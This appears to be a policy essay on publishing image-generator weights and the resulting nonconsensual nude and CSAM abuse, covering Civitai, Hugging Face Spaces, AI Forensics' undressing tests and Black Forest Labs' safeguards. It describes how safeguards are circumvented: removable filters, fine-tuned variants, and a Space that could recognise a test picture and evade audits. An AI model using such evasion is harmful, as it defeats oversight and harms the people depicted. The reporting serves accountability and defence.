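The benefit to research is the easiest to demonstrate. Gandikota and colleagues needed to change Stable Diffusion's weights to erase nudity from the model, and others needed to change them to show that erased concepts return. Bengio and colleagues write that open-weight models help security research and improve access, transparency and reproducibility, and that developers of closed models often adopt safeguards first tried on open ones. In October 2023 more than 1,800 people signed a statement organised by Mozilla arguing that public access and scrutiny make AI safer.

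Hosted models can also refuse people who are trying to prevent harm. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the guardrails of American models hindered Hugging Face's response to an automated cyberattack, so it turned to an open Chinese model. That case involved language models, but a comparable one for images would be a researcher who needs lawful nudes of invented adults to test a nudity filter and whose hosted generator refuses to make them.

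Someone who runs a generator at home leaves no record with a company. That privacy matters to a person illustrating a memoir about abuse, or to a cartoonist whose government monitors people. A company also can't withdraw the model, raise its price or impose a rule like Midjourney's on satire. Offenders get the same privacy, because open weights can't be restricted to legitimate users.

Open weights let people adapt a generator to needs its developer neglected, without waiting for a large company to do it. In September 2022, within weeks of Stable Diffusion's release, the Japanese company rinna retrained it on pictures with Japanese captions. The company wanted Japanese words to produce images of what they mean in Japan, so that "salaryman" would produce a Japanese office worker. Researchers at Stanford University adapted Stable Diffusion to generate chest X-rays from radiologists' descriptions.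 These images can help train diagnostic software when real scans are scarce.

Competition authorities have been sympathetic to open release. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission wrote in July 2024 that open-weight models could encourage innovation, cut costs and give consumers more choice. In *Open source AI project*, published on the French data protection authority's research site, Berkouk and Charles (2025) credit the free exchange of models and datasets with some of AI's greatest successes, but warn that it also makes personal data hard to trace as models spread.

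Lawful adult work is the most awkward argument for releasing weights. Many hosted services refuse nudity, partly because they can't tell whether the person shown has agreed. That shuts out an artist who draws erotic comics about invented adults, or a performer who wants to make pictures of herself. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, accept that people make explicit AI pictures for consensual reasons, although their work is about detecting abuse. The European ban also allows pictures made with explicit consent. But sex workers are also victims of fake nudes, and other people seldom treat them as victims, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat*. Anyone who defends open models to protect sex workers' livelihoods has to count that harm too.

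### The case against

A developer can't recall published weights when it discovers a new kind of abuse. Stability AI could improve its next model, but copies of the first Stable Diffusion model, released in 2022, still work as well as they did then.

The evidence that releasing the weights matters is strongest for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making CSAM with AI.

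The finding is limited because investigators can usually identify the tool only for material they discover, and the update does not give the share that comes from open models. The update also came out a month before the mass misuse of Grok, which showed that closed weights do not always prevent abuse.

For adults, the clearest numbers come from *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study of what people share on Hugging Face and on Civitai, a website for image and video models. It identified almost 35,000 model variants made to depict particular real people, mostly on Civitai. 96% of the variants depicted women, and users had downloaded the variants almost 15 million times since November 2022. The subjects ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. The download count doesn't show how many fake nudes were made, since one person may download dozens of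 variants and some people wanted only a harmless portrait. But many of the variants' descriptions signaled a sexual purpose.

Japanese captions, X-rays, privacy and competition all require open weights, but not a generator that can undress a stranger. Of the uses defended above, only adult work and some safety research depend on the model's ability to draw nudity. A developer could therefore keep most of the benefits of releasing the weights if it could permanently remove that ability without making the model much worse at drawing people, but no developer has yet shown that it can do this.

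### From the developer to a finished app

Most people who make fake nudes never download any weights. They use a website or app that someone else built on an open model, and they may not know which model it is. Kamachee and colleagues describe this as a supply chain. The last column below adds what each party could do to reduce the harm.

| Who | What they do | What they could do about abuse |
|---|---|---|
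| Developer | Trains the model and publishes the weights | Remove abilities before release; test; refuse to publish |
| Distribution platform | Stores models and helps people find them | Remove models made for abuse; ban repeat uploaders |
| Modifier | Fine-tunes a model and uploads the new version | Refuse to make or share a version meant for abuse |
| App operator | Puts a simple interface on a modified model | Check requests and results, as any hosted service can |
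| Social networks and other websites | Carry the finished pictures | Remove pictures and advertisements for the apps |

Kamachee and colleagues think action would achieve most at the level of developers and platforms, because only a few of these are important, while a great many people modify the models. Video is similarly concentrated. They counted sexual variants of ten popular open-weight video generators on Civitai and a site that archives Civitai's models, and one model family accounted for 62% of the variants.

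The operators at the end of the chain reach far more people than the modifiers do. The research firm Graphika counted 34 providers of synthetic intimate imagery that together drew more than 24 million visitors in September 2023, about a year after Stable Diffusion's release. That timing fits Kamachee and colleagues' account, in which open models and the easy-to-use software built around them made such services cheap to set up. But some of the providers may not have used Stable Diffusion, and cruder tools for faking nudes had existed since 2017.

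People also download modified models, change them again and upload the results, so a model can have several generations of descendants. A platform that deletes one file leaves the model's descendants in place unless it knows how they are related. Berkouk and Charles worked on mapping the genealogy of models on Hugging Face. Such a map could help a platform find the descendants of a model it has removed, at least when uploaders honestly state which model they started from.

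### Civitai's ban

Civitai had long forbidden sexual pictures of real people but let users share models for generating images of real people. In May 2025 it banned those models too. It acted under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their work, and users organised to save copies. More than 5,000 of the banned models soon reappeared on Hugging Face.

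Bans still seem to have some effect. If the count in *Deepfakes on Demand* is a fair guide to how many banned models existed, only about one in seven turned up again on Hugging Face. The two counts used different methods, and people surely kept other copies on their own disks or moved them elsewhere. But a model on a stranger's disk is much harder for a casual user to find than one that appears in a search on a popular website.

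Hugging Face was slow to remove the copies. In July 2025 its spokesperson told Transformer, for *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, that the company's team was always working to identify content that broke the rules, and invited people to report it. The reporters had already sent the company a list of the pages they had found. When they checked again in June 2026, for *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, Hugging Face had removed some or all of what the users behind those pages had uploaded, but most of their accounts appeared to still exist and similar tools were available.

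### The AI Forensics study of Hugging Face

The European non-profit AI Forensics studied a different part of Hugging Face, its Spaces, which are small web apps where visitors can try a model without downloading it. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (28 July 2026) tested the models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces by giving each one an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and a plainly worded request to undress her. Seven of the nine models complied. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse requests of this kind, according to Stan (2026) in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*.

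Nine is a small sample, and one request per model is too few to measure how often each would comply. But the researchers chose the tools that visitors see first and didn't disguise what they wanted, so a determined user would probably have done at least as well.

They also reviewed nearly 500 Spaces for safeguards. About 3% showed evidence of checking finished pictures, and none checked requests or uploaded photographs. According to Europa Press' *Hugging Face apenas frena los 'deepfakes' que desnudan a mujeres y menores* (2026), the few existing checks were a function available with Stable Diffusion. Four years after the model's release, this removable filter was still almost the only protection the researchers found.

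To learn what people wanted from such tools, AI Forensics set up its own image-editing Spaces that recorded requests without carrying them out. It did not advertise them as sexual. The Spaces received more than a thousand requests in a week, and 73% were sexual. Of those, 83% (about 61% of all requests) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Women were the target in 95% of these cases, and nearly 7% of the sexual requests involved a minor.

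A few people could account for many of the requests, particularly since users have a reason to try again when a Space never delivers a picture. People refused by other services may also be the most likely to try an unknown new tool. We therefore can't infer from these figures how people use image editors in general, but the operator of an unmoderated editor can expect similar requests. Of the requests for intimate fakes, 96% concerned people who were not public figures.

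Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. The company describes its approach as "responsible openness" and says it invests heavily in safeguards. Its reply to the study appears in a 30 July letter to the company from Senator Margaret Hassan, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress. The company had told *Wired* that there was a "gap" in how far some makers of image-editing tools had adopted safeguards, and that it was working on this. It had also said that filtering requests or scanning results across the whole platform was not technically possible.

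AI Forensics responded in August with a working prototype. Bouchaud and Faddoul's program sends a test picture to a Space, then checks whether the result is sexual and still shows the same face. It checks the face because a sexual picture is an intimate fake only if it shows a particular person. They found that 83% of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces used the same framework, which lets other programs send them requests automatically. Most of these Spaces can therefore be tested automatically, despite some people's objection that nobody can moderate all Spaces because they contain whatever code their makers write. Using the prototype, they found several Spaces that could undress an arbitrary person.

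The prototype only tests each tool from time to time, whereas Hugging Face had spoken of filtering every request, so it doesn't quite refute the company. Testing may still be enough for a platform, which can suspend a Space that fails until the maker adds a filter. The prototype's threshold for "the same face" is arbitrary. It misses fakes of celebrities that need no uploaded photograph, and it can miss pictures that sexualise someone who stays dressed. A dishonest maker could also try to recognise the test picture and refuse only that one.

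AI Forensics criticizes Hugging Face for leaving safeguards to people who mostly don't add any, not for making the models. This is hard to excuse for Spaces, because the platform hosts those apps and has much the same opportunity to intervene as any other hosted service, whereas it can't see how people use weights they have downloaded. Hugging Face also can't easily cite a lack of money now that Nvidia has bought it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, argues that the purchase makes it more pressing for the platform to enforce its own rules.

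Hassan asked how many such tools Hugging Face had identified and removed, and set a 20 August deadline for answers. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content. The European ban now in force may apply directly to some of these tools, since a Space that edits photographs is arguably a finished system with its maker as the provider. But many makers are individuals who use only a screen name, so regulators will probably find it easier to start with the platform.

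### What a more careful open release contains

Three of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion founded Black Forest Labs, a German company that sells hosted generators and publishes weights. In June 2025 it published the weights of FLUX.1 Kontext dev, which can generate images from text and edit photographs, and documented the model's safeguards in some detail.

| | Stable Diffusion 1 (2022) | FLUX.1 Kontext dev (2025) |
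|---|---|---|
| Training data | Lightly filtered web pictures | Filtered for several kinds of sexual content; later-stage data also checked for known CSAM |
| Further training against abuse | None reported | Several rounds, aimed at CSAM and intimate fakes |
| Outside tests for these abuses | None reported | Repeated during development and again before release |
| Safety filter | Supplied, but removable | Supplied and removable, but the licence requires a filter or human review |
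| Commercial use | Allowed | Needs a separate licence |

Black Forest Labs worked with the Internet Watch Foundation to find known abuse images in its data. Outside testers tried to get prohibited images from 21 intermediate versions of the model and its hosted version, using text requests and uploaded photographs. After the release, the company promised to send takedown requests to services that misuse its models, and said it might randomly check whether known operators were using filters.

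Charging for commercial use also helps with safety, because a business that wants to build a product on the model has to identify itself and sign a contract that Black Forest Labs can end. The operator of an anonymous nudification site won't ask for a licence, but a payment company or web host may be more willing to drop the site if the model's owner can show that it is breaching the model's licence terms.

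Black Forest Labs reported that the model showed very high resilience and did better than similar open models. These results are hard to check because its release documentation gave no failure rates. It also reported no tests after fine-tuning. Doing better than similar models is a low standard if those models comply with nearly every request.

Outside research has found misuse of its earlier work. *Deepfakes on Demand* found that people were building model variants that depict real people on FLUX as well as on Stable Diffusion. Some of the CSAM add-ons that Suriyakumar and colleagues tested were for FLUX.1-dev, published in August 2024. These findings show that offenders will put effort into retraining a good open model, and a developer should assume that they will try it with the next one. They don't show that the newer safeguards fail, because both concern a model released before the fuller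 programme of 2025.

Black Forest Labs' programme is nevertheless a large improvement on 2022, and other developers could afford much of it. To make it convincing, a developer would have to publish the failure rates that testers found, let testers retrain the model as well as prompt it, and report how many takedown requests it sent and how many succeeded. Before the release, it could also agree with the main distribution platforms on how they will handle variants made for abuse. The evidence from Civitai and Hugging Face suggests that a developer that waits until such variants appear will be trying to remove copies that have already spread.

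### Hosting first and opening later

A developer can also put off the decision to publish a model's weights by hosting the model first. Black Forest Labs released the hosted versions of FLUX.1 Kontext about four weeks before the downloadable version. Stability AI offered Stable Diffusion 3 through an API in April 2024 and published the weights of a smaller version in June.

The reason to wait is that the two possible mistakes are unequal. A developer that hosts a harmless model for too long can still publish it, whereas one that publishes a harmful model is stuck with the result. Let p be the chance that publishing would do more harm than good, L the net loss in that case, q the chance that a period of hosting would reveal the problem in time, and d the cost of the delay. Hosting first is worthwhile when

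p · q · L > d

If the developer thinks releasing the weights has a 20% chance of a bad outcome, and hosting the model first would reveal the problem half the time, waiting has a 10% chance of preventing the loss. Waiting therefore makes sense when that loss would be more than ten times the loss from delay. Since it would include intimate fakes that nobody can withdraw, a delay of a few months will often be justified.

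The weak point is q. From hosting a model, a developer learns what people ask for, which requests get past its filters and what innocent users complain about. It learns almost nothing about what people will do to the model by retraining it, because users can't retrain a hosted model. A month of smooth hosting can therefore make the developer more confident without giving it much evidence about open weights. To learn more, it could invite outside researchers to fine-tune the model on the developer's computers, where the weights can't leak as Stable Diffusion's did during its test.

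Four or eight weeks is also a short time to learn anything, and neither company seems to have named a result that would have made it keep the weights private. Without such a condition, hosting first doesn't protect anyone. It is mainly a way to earn money from a new model before giving it away, which is a good business reason to do it.

A long delay eventually loses its value. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. If a developer hosts its generator for a year before publishing the weights, people may already be able to download something similar, so publishing would add less harm and less benefit than it would have at the start. Platforms and child-protection groups can use the year to prepare detectors for the new model's pictures and variants, but only if the developer gives them access before everyone else.
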